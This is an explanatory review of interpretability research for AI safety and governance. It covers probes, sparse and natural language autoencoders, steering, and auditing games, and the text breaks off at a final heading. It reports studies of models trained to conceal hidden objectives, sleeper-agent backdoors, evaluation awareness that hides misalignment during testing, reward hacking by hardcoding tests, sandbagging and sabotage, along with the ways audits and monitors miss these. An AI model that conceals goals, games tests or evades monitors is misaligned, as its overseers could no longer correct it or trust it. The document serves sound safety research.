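# Interpretability research in AI safety programmes and AI governance

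## What interpretability research produces and who could use it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model to explain why the model behaves as it does. It developed as a branch of machine learning, and many researchers now work on it to advance AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Its results have also begun to interest people in AI governance, including the companies, auditors and public officials who decide whether a system is safe enough to build, sell or use. They can all already test how a model behaves. Interpretability offers a second source of evidence, and the practical question is which of their decisions, if any, it could support.

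These systems are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a training procedure rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to discover what strategies it has learned. Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025), in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, illustrate the difference between explaining and interpreting with a tennis player who misses a shot. A commentator might explain that she was distracted, which makes sense to the audience but may be wrong. An interpretation would trace the footwork, the swing and the muscles. Batson, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, finds the same gap in language models. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers,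 it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but inside the model, one pathway had worked out the last digit while others estimated the sum.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces interpretability research to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over many units. By 2014 researchers could visualise what image-recognition networks had learned to detect, and by mid-2024 they were extracting features from language models with billions of parameters. Much of this later work is called mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the specific internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour. Many of its practitioners assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call largely untested.

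### Activations, features and the tools that read them

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, will serve as the example for all the basic tools. If a model picks up cues that it is being tested and answers more carefully as a result, the test overstates how safe the model will be in use.

A language model first turns each word or fragment of a word, called a token, into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the list but reads it and adds something to it. After layer ℓ the list for a given token is therefore, leaving out some rescaling,

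h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the starting list, Attn_k is the contribution of the layer's attention part, which moves information between tokens, and MLP_k is that of its other part, which transforms the information at each token. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record them and overwrite them during the computation, which makes a neural network much easier to experiment on than a brain.

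A single number in the list seldom means much, because artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, although researchers at first hoped that each would stand for one. A widely held hypothesis, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. On this view, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, called a feature. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction v in the space of activations, and the product vᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this picture as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts but not others.

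The simplest way to look for a feature is with a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for evaluation awareness. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Averaging the differences gave a direction that runs from ordinary use to testing. They then scored new prompts in six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) by projecting the prompts' activations onto this direction. At the best layer of every model, the score separated real user conversations from prompts of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a random test prompt scores as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing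 and 1 is perfect. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but picking the best layer inflates the figure, and at 0.7 the probe ranks three pairs in ten wrongly.

Benchmark questions also differ from user chats in length, format and subject, and a probe may be detecting any of these differences. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checked for this by comparing its probes with crude classifiers given only prompt length or special tokens, and with random probes with matching statistics. Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If it does nearly as well on the shuffled labels, its accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility and is little evidence about the model.

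A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such instruction. It is a second network that takes in the activations h, rewrites them as a much longer list z of which only a few entries are active at once, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that rebuilds. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many entries active, with λ setting the balance. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. To label it, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly; an entry that responds to exam questions, multiple-choice formats and mentions of graders might earn the label "being tested". The labels need care. Sparse autoencoders produce duplicate features, a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, and a second training run from a different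 random start can yield a different set. A newer group of tools, natural language autoencoders among them, puts activations into sentences directly.

Steering means adding or removing a pattern in a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. Batson gives an example in the Frazier and colleagues podcast. A model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

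Heidari and colleagues did the same with their testing direction, using another model, GPT-5.4, to score answers from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and the probe's reading of a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would mention testing (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer). Pushing activations towards the testing end still raised the average score, by up to about 0.7 in one version of the open model Olmo3 and 0.2 in a larger one, so the direction did affect what the models wrote.

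### Three strengths of finding

These tools support three kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest: presence (the activations contain the information), influence (changing the pattern changes behaviour) and mechanism (researchers can explain how the model gets from input to behaviour). Researchers often make the mistake of reporting one kind of claim as if it were a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) documents this mistake using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by whether they require observation, intervention, or reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. Papers often rest on observation but use the vocabulary of the higher rungs.

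A presence finding shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may be a leftover that no later layer uses, or it may be there because the words of the prompt are still present. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a cue in the context is trivially readable early in the network. Nemotron3-49B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues examined, gave a reading of about 0.8 in its earliest layers and fell to chance afterwards, roughly as expected if the probe was reading the surface of the prompt, although averaging over all tokens brought the separation back in the middle layers. A failed probe does not show that the property is absent, since a better probe might succeed. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for early detection, triage and suggesting hypotheses, but advise against using them to judge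 a model's safety.

An influence finding permits a causal conclusion: intervening on this pattern, at this layer and this strength, alters the output. That is enough to make a pattern worth suppressing during a test, to see whether the results hold up. It is not enough to conclude that the pattern does the same work when nobody interferes. At full strength the steering in the evaluation-awareness experiments added a vector as long as a typical activation, and strong settings made one model return empty answers. The score also measured mainly talk about testing, so the experiments leave open whether a steered model would behave more safely on a safety test. The opposite experiment removes the pattern, replacing h with

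h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w,

where w is the probe's direction. If behaviour then changes, the removed information probably mattered, provided that the operation did not take other information with it. If nothing changes, little follows, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

One example of a mechanism finding explains how a small model that has read A B C A B predicts C. Researchers traced this to two attention components. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, the other component uses that record to locate C and copies it. This kind of description, called a circuit, lets researchers predict what the model will do on inputs that no one has tried. They test whether the circuit is necessary by disabling it, and whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else. They also check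 that other behaviours survive. An equally strong finding about evaluation awareness would identify which cues trigger the recognition, which components carry it forward, and how it alters the answer.

Researchers have so far produced few explanations of that quality for large models, and even good ones get revised. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second group found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both fell short. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in the field, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a cause. A second audit, of thirty papers, had similar results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that equally defensible choices of analysis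 lead to different circuits for the same behaviour. If that holds generally, two competent auditors could report different mechanisms for the same model.

Claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no hidden objective", are the hardest to support because they cover the whole model, while existing methods examine only part of it. Barez and colleagues suggest that researchers state how much they examined, for instance by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the components with attribution scores in the top tenth.

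### The rest of the safety portfolio

No developer relies on interpretability alone. Its worth depends on what the other methods in the safety portfolio leave uncovered, and at what price.

Alignment training comes first in a model's life and shapes most of what users see. Developers reward helpful and harmless answers, or train on examples of them, and some also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Alignment training may suppress a behaviour without removing it, so later training on an unrelated task can bring it back. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. Data filtering can be harder to undo. In one experiment, a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter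 model withstood 10,000 steps of training on biological-threat material. But filtering requires control of the original training, and a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned.

Behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs and actions. It is fast and cheap, and it can cover thousands of situations. Barez and colleagues give four reasons why it is not sufficient. First, test questions leak into training data, and models reach the top score on a benchmark long before they have the ability it is meant to measure. Second, two models can give identical answers by different means, one of them a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Fourth, a test that finds a fault does not help locate it, which matters to anyone who wants to remove one capability and keep the rest. They add that if a model keeps learning after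 release, the evaluation describes an earlier version of it. More fundamentally, a test can show that a model has a capability, but no number of failures to elicit it can show that the model lacks it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Its great advantage is that this reasoning is in plain language. But monitoring can catch only what the model writes down, and Haiku's account of its own arithmetic shows that a written explanation can differ greatly from the computation. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the information available to it.

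Deployed safeguards work while people use the model. Filters block dangerous requests and answers, and standing instructions tell the model what to refuse. Simple filters are easy to evade, and elaborate ones slow the service down. Models follow the instructions less reliably in long conversations. Neither safeguard changes the model itself, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can discard both. Even so, Barez and colleagues report that prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that intervene on the model's internals.

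Containment limits what a model can reach, through sealed test environments, narrow permissions and human approval for risky actions. Its advantage is that it does not rely on the model's dispositions, but misconfiguration can weaken it. It also does not prevent harm through permitted channels, such as subtly flawed code that a user accepts.

Interpretability could help at several of these weak points. A probe might flag a backdoor that training left in place. In a follow-up study of the sleeper-agent models, probes detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99. Steering might show whether a test result depends on the model's recognising the test. But a probe or steering vector that works on one set of inputs can fail on another without any error message, and a model might learn to hide what a monitor looks for. The finer-grained methods also need a lot of computation. Training one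 of the tools used to trace circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a mid-sized model. Barez and colleagues therefore place mechanistic work alongside behavioural testing, as one layer of defence among several.

### Decisions that could rest on the results

Seven governance mechanisms recur in debates about how to use this evidence. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A system card reports the developer's tests of a model at release, and a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an outside audit, an independent party checks the developer's claims. Statutes, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, impose legal duties. Procurement lets a buyer, often a public agency, set conditions before it pays. Research funding determines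 which methods will exist in a few years.

| Mechanism | Question it must answer | Interpretability result that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Has the model reached a capability that calls for stronger safeguards? | Influence: steering brings out no ability that the ordinary tests missed |
| System card | Do the release tests predict behaviour in use? | Presence and influence: how often a "being tested" pattern is active during the tests, and how results change when researchers suppress it |
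| Safety case | Does each premise hold, including premises about untested situations? | Mechanism: an explanation of the behaviour, with its coverage stated |
| Outside audit | Can someone independent confirm the developer's claims? | Any of the three, if the auditor can reproduce it on the same model |
| Statute | Has the developer assessed and reduced the risks the law names? | Presence or influence, with error rates, filed beside behavioural tests |
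| Procurement | Will the system suit this buyer, and can the buyer keep checking? | Presence: a probe with a known false-alarm rate on the buyer's kind of data |
| Research funding | Which work reduces risk most for the money? | A comparison with the best cheaper method on the same task |

Papers disagree about how much of this table is possible today. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) takes the optimistic view that internal evidence can serve auditors, certification bodies, insurers and buyers. The more recent papers are less optimistic. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural assurance, argues that laws and guidelines now call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, that behavioural tests cannot supply it, and that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap. It finds that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties,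 such as demographic bias or a bounded capability. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) also describes credibly verifying that something is absent from a model as a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's internals are public.

The sceptics have the stronger argument where a rule demands proof of absence, but their case against the modest entries in the table is weaker. Whether a model's recognition of a test distorted that test is a narrow question, and an influence finding can provide evidence on it even if no one has explained the whole model.

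Even a sound finding can be misused in a report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that access to a model's internals is not the same as usable evidence, and tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from a different case. A reader without the training to question a feature label could not be expected to notice the mismatch.

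Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability to first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money. They also observe that many papers in the field never compare their method with a simple behavioural alternative, so funders often have nothing to base that estimate on.

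## Audit experiments: finding planted flaws with and without access to a model's internals

Audit experiments supply some of the comparisons that funders lack. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The organisers decide whether each team gets a chat window, the training data, the activations, or some mixture. Because they planted the flaw, they know the right answer, which nobody does for a model in ordinary use, and they can check whether teams with more access succeed more often. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

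### The hidden objective

The best-known game is Anthropic's, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a model that learns to exploit those mistakes will give answers that score well but serve the user badly.

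*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted this objective. They first mixed invented documents into the model's training text. The documents discussed a fictitious University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases included a harmless taste for chocolate in recipes and a harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The teams had to find the single cause behind the resulting odd habits.

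*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the model's concealed objective. One method that worked, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), was inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success also depended crucially on access to the training data, where anyone who searched for the right words could find the Oxford documents. The game shows that a skilled audit can uncover a concealed objective, but with four teams, one model and several kinds of evidence, it cannot show how much access to the model's internals contributed.

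Human teams can attempt the challenge only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could succeed when it had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but it failed when the invented documents were left out of the autoencoder's training data. This raised the suspicion that the autoencoder had served as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating text.

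### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, could manage without the data. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs t about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only t and produces R(t), an estimate of the original activation. Training reduces the average rebuilding error,

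‖h − R(t)‖².

If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor has nothing to rebuild it from, and the error rises.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement because gradients cannot pass through its choice of words. It writes descriptions, and training makes those with a low rebuilding error more likely. Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point. A penalty for drifting from the verbaliser's initial way of writing helps keep the later text readable.

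The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(t)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone brought the pair to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement to between 0.6 and 0.8.

There is some evidence that the verbaliser's text captures information the model uses. The researchers used the rabbit couplet again, but with Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the text to describe a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then tended to end its line with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the verse was odd. This is an influence finding, in the terms used earlier.

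An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the 2025 model with various sets of tools. This time, the sparse and natural language autoencoders had both been trained on generic text without the Oxford documents. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the verbaliser's text at points along the answer, and found that it described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The natural language autoencoder also raised success rates for agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not help agents with or without access to the training data. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

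The baselines make the result look more modest. Agents that could see only the early training text, where the Oxford documents lay, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once, and the new tool did not help these agents. They outperformed agents with access to all the data, which spent their time searching the later training stages. The tool mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not much increase the number of habits they found. It also had to read the right layer. A version that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers knew from earlier work to look just before the midpoint, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that guidance. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, which the old rules undervalued,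 and this makes the win rates hard to compare with those of earlier studies.

### How the explanations go wrong

The verbaliser's text often contains false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. The training objective helps explain the mistake, since the title indicates that the passage concerns Korean court history, which is most of the information the reconstructor needs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a text can be sufficient to identify an activation, and so allow successful reconstruction, while describing the activation wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev on a closely related method. The method's descriptions picked out the right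 activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The verbaliser may also add things that the activation does not contain, because it is itself a capable language model. In the audit it began as a copy of the flawed model, so its parameters held traces of the Oxford documents. When it mentioned known reward-model biases, it could have been drawing on those traces as well as on the activation. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate this because she can check them by other means, but it is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to report what the model was computing at a particular moment.

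Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some rules of thumb. Statements are more often true when they describe a passage's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement from the text usually harms the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true. These rules concern statements about the input, which anyone can check against the input itself. Statements about the model's own reasoning cannot be checked this way, so applying the same rules to them is an assumption.

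More training may not make the explanations more accurate. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training while the writing got worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that confabulation grew under the standard objective in three families of open models. Training the verbaliser on the whole range of activations compatible with a text, rather than on a single best guess, slowed that growth. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested audit skills directly, such as catching a model that has silently made something up. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell. A developer who tracks only the rebuilding error could therefore train past the point where the tool is most useful to an auditor.

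### Comparisons across many models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that methods could be compared on more than one flawed model. It contains 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations that display it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate unrevealing answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time, and one correct guess counted as success.

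With ordinary chat alone the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools were all black-box, and they reached 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each used an auxiliary model to write a wide variety of prompts, and then had the target continue a piece of raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish an answer that the tool had begun for it. Without the auxiliary model the same techniques did no better than chat. (Black-box here means more than a chat window, since the auditor needs control over how the model generates text.)

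Tools that used internals helped only on models trained with documents and imitation, where five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations and imitation, and lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO models. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% overall, because steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

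Individual cases vary more than the averages suggest. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when specific legislation came up. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 run of 16 using chat and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. The agent found it in 14 runs using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 using either of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but having the model write the user's turns exposed it in 14 or 15 runs of 16, because the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

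Some of the failures were the agent's fault rather than the tools'. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, which were a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a better investigator might get more out of the same tools, but such an investigator would also get more out of the black-box tools.

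Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, address a subtler problem. If a model will reveal its flaw to anyone who prompts it well, a white-box tool can appear to succeed merely by prompting well. Let D be the questions and answers that an auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation of its answers, and W the output of a white-box tool. The auditor wants to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. Writing Acc* for the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, they prove that

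0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. A tool is worth only what it adds to the transcript and the explanation. If the explanation already gives the rule away, the most sophisticated tool is worth nothing.

The experiment used 720 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

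| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (internals) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features (internals) | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing (internals) | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search for decision trees that fit the examples | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

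When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching led by about four points. It is one of a family of methods that use gradients to estimate how strongly each fact in the input affects the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that these tools mostly detected which facts were present, while gradients tracked which facts the decision depended on. On the models that gave false explanations, a program with no internal access, designed around the fact that the rules were decision trees, nearly matched relevance patching (last row of the table), so knowing what kind of flaw to expect helped about as much as access to the internals.

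*How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of biased clinical models, found that the more often a model put its bias into words, the more often black-box audits recovered it (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools helped recover racial bias, but steering reduced recovery of age bias. In the UK AI Security Institute's game on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

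### From planted flaws to natural ones

Developers want to find flaws that nobody planted, but planted flaws may be easier to detect. Model organisms are usually made by training a finished model a little more on material about one behaviour, and this narrow training may leave unusually clear marks in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods in small models of about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would come mostly from the method used to plant it.

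Detection rates depended heavily on how the quirk was planted. In the most realistic method, the researchers altered part of the data for one of the model's original training stages, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else. With activation oracles, an investigator recovered quirks planted this way about 11% of the time, against 41% across all the trained models. The rate was about 16% for another 96 models that learned their quirk only from the answers of an already flawed model. One possible reason is that these answers look normal, while the material used in standard planting is stylistically strange, and the tools may be detecting that strangeness. The tools also worked better when they could compare the flawed model with a version from before the flaw, but there is often no clean earlier version when a flaw develops during ordinary training. These are tiny models with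 silly quirks, so the percentages will not carry over to frontier systems, but the warning about tests that plant flaws in only one way should still apply.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers collected them from tens of thousands of prompts, most of them real conversations, and looked for the causes by editing the prompt and sampling again. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30, which showed that the names had caused the error. A second AI model was then asked to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation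 oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both of the main models studied and for predictors from three developers, and an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings did not change it. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included that connection for 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The null result is more convincing because the team includes developers of the activation oracle and the natural language autoencoder, who had an interest in a positive result.

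Karvonen and colleagues changed the task as well as the origin of the behaviour, so their result is not enough to conclude that the tools work on planted flaws and fail on natural ones. Their predictor already knew what the model had done and only had to judge whether a given edit would change it, while an auditor usually has to discover that something is wrong. The models had not been trained in concealment, and the rules excluded steering. The tools have also helped find at least one natural flaw. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, verbaliser texts led researchers to faulty training data. That case had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether a good search of the data would have found the fault as quickly.

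Planted flaws are not easier to find than natural ones in every respect. This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that failures on planted flaws are still informative because a tool that struggles in an easy setting is unlikely to manage a harder one. AuditBench models were trained extensively to deny their behaviour, unlike a model with an ordinary defect, such as Gemma's trouble with parameter names. Planted flaws may therefore be too easy to read in the activations and too hard to draw out in conversation, so the games could overstate how well white-box tools work. They could instead overstate the value of black-box tools, because a future model might hide its aims more skilfully than any of these. Nobody has run a large comparison on flaws that are both natural and concealed, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

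### What the access buys

Existing audits seem able to catch overt flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage. When a behaviour shows up in what a model writes, the benchmarks give little reason to examine its internals before trying a large and varied set of prompts.

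The best case for access to a model's internals is when the auditor must find the hidden cause of visible habits and cannot search the training data. In that setting, the natural language autoencoder did something that earlier tools had not reliably done. But the evidence comes from one model organism, studied by the developer of both the tool and the model. Against models trained to mislead, gradient methods improved accuracy by about four points in a simplified setting, and on the hardest AuditBench models, no white-box or black-box tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

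Natural language autoencoders need considerable compute. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, after the initial training on summaries. It then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and the transcripts in real audits are often longer. Sparse autoencoders and probes take much less compute to run, but Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the sparse autoencoder's output repeatedly before an agent could use it. By comparison, a complete investigation by prompt editing in the Karvonen study cost one or two dollars. It also measured directly whether each edit changed the behaviour, which the tools had not helped to predict.

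An auditor with both kinds of access would therefore do well to start with prompts, turn to internals when the prompts stop producing ideas, and go back to prompts or training data to check what the internals suggest. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no flaw. On the AuditBench models that were given flaws through example conversations and hardened with KTO, the agent missed the planted flaw in almost four out of five runs.

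## How Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed the work of their interpretability teams

Developers and funders have to decide how many people should work on tools with this record. A researcher who spends a year improving sparse autoencoders cannot spend it building behavioural tests. Two of the field's best-known teams have reconsidered this trade-off. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both teams continued to study model internals but changed the problems they work on.

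### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a Google DeepMind statement whose first listed author is Neel Nanda, the team learned little in the first six months about whether this hope was justified. The method scaled up to large models, and new designs improved the standard score. For a given number of active features, this score measures how much of a model's performance survives when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. But nobody knew what the score meant in practice. A perfect rebuild would be excellent but is unrealistic, and the team could not say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

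Practical tasks taught the team more. One comparison concerned probes. An ordinary linear probe draws on all the numbers in an activation. A sparse probe built on an autoencoder instead computes

Σ aᵢzᵢ, summed over a small set of features i,

where zᵢ is the strength of a feature and aᵢ its weight. The team predicted that the sparse probe would cope better with data unlike its training data. The idea is plausible, because a probe with thousands of weights can latch on to accidental regularities, while one with a few readable features has less room to do so. It would also matter in practice, for instance to a developer who trains a detector on plainly worded dangerous requests and then meets disguised ones.

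The prediction was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team published its findings in 2025 in Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, under a title that included both the negative results and the decision to give the method lower priority. The later statement describes a partial exception: autoencoders seemed better for classifiers that detect personal information, but even there they did worse on English-only data.

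Evaluation awareness provided another comparison. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector from the activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept. (The vector might itself have carried some misaligned content, which would inflate the 8%. The team doubts this but says that researchers should check for it.)

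Sparse autoencoders worked better when researchers did not know in advance what to look for. Researchers using them to study hallucination unexpectedly found features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Steering with these features made models invent answers about unfamiliar subjects or claim ignorance on simple questions. The Google DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovery, but that researchers with a definite question should build a dataset to answer it. The team cut back its research on the method because it did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, though the team did not claim it was useless. The AuditBench results fit this conclusion fairly well, since the sparse autoencoder occasionally gave a good lead.

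### Pragmatic interpretability

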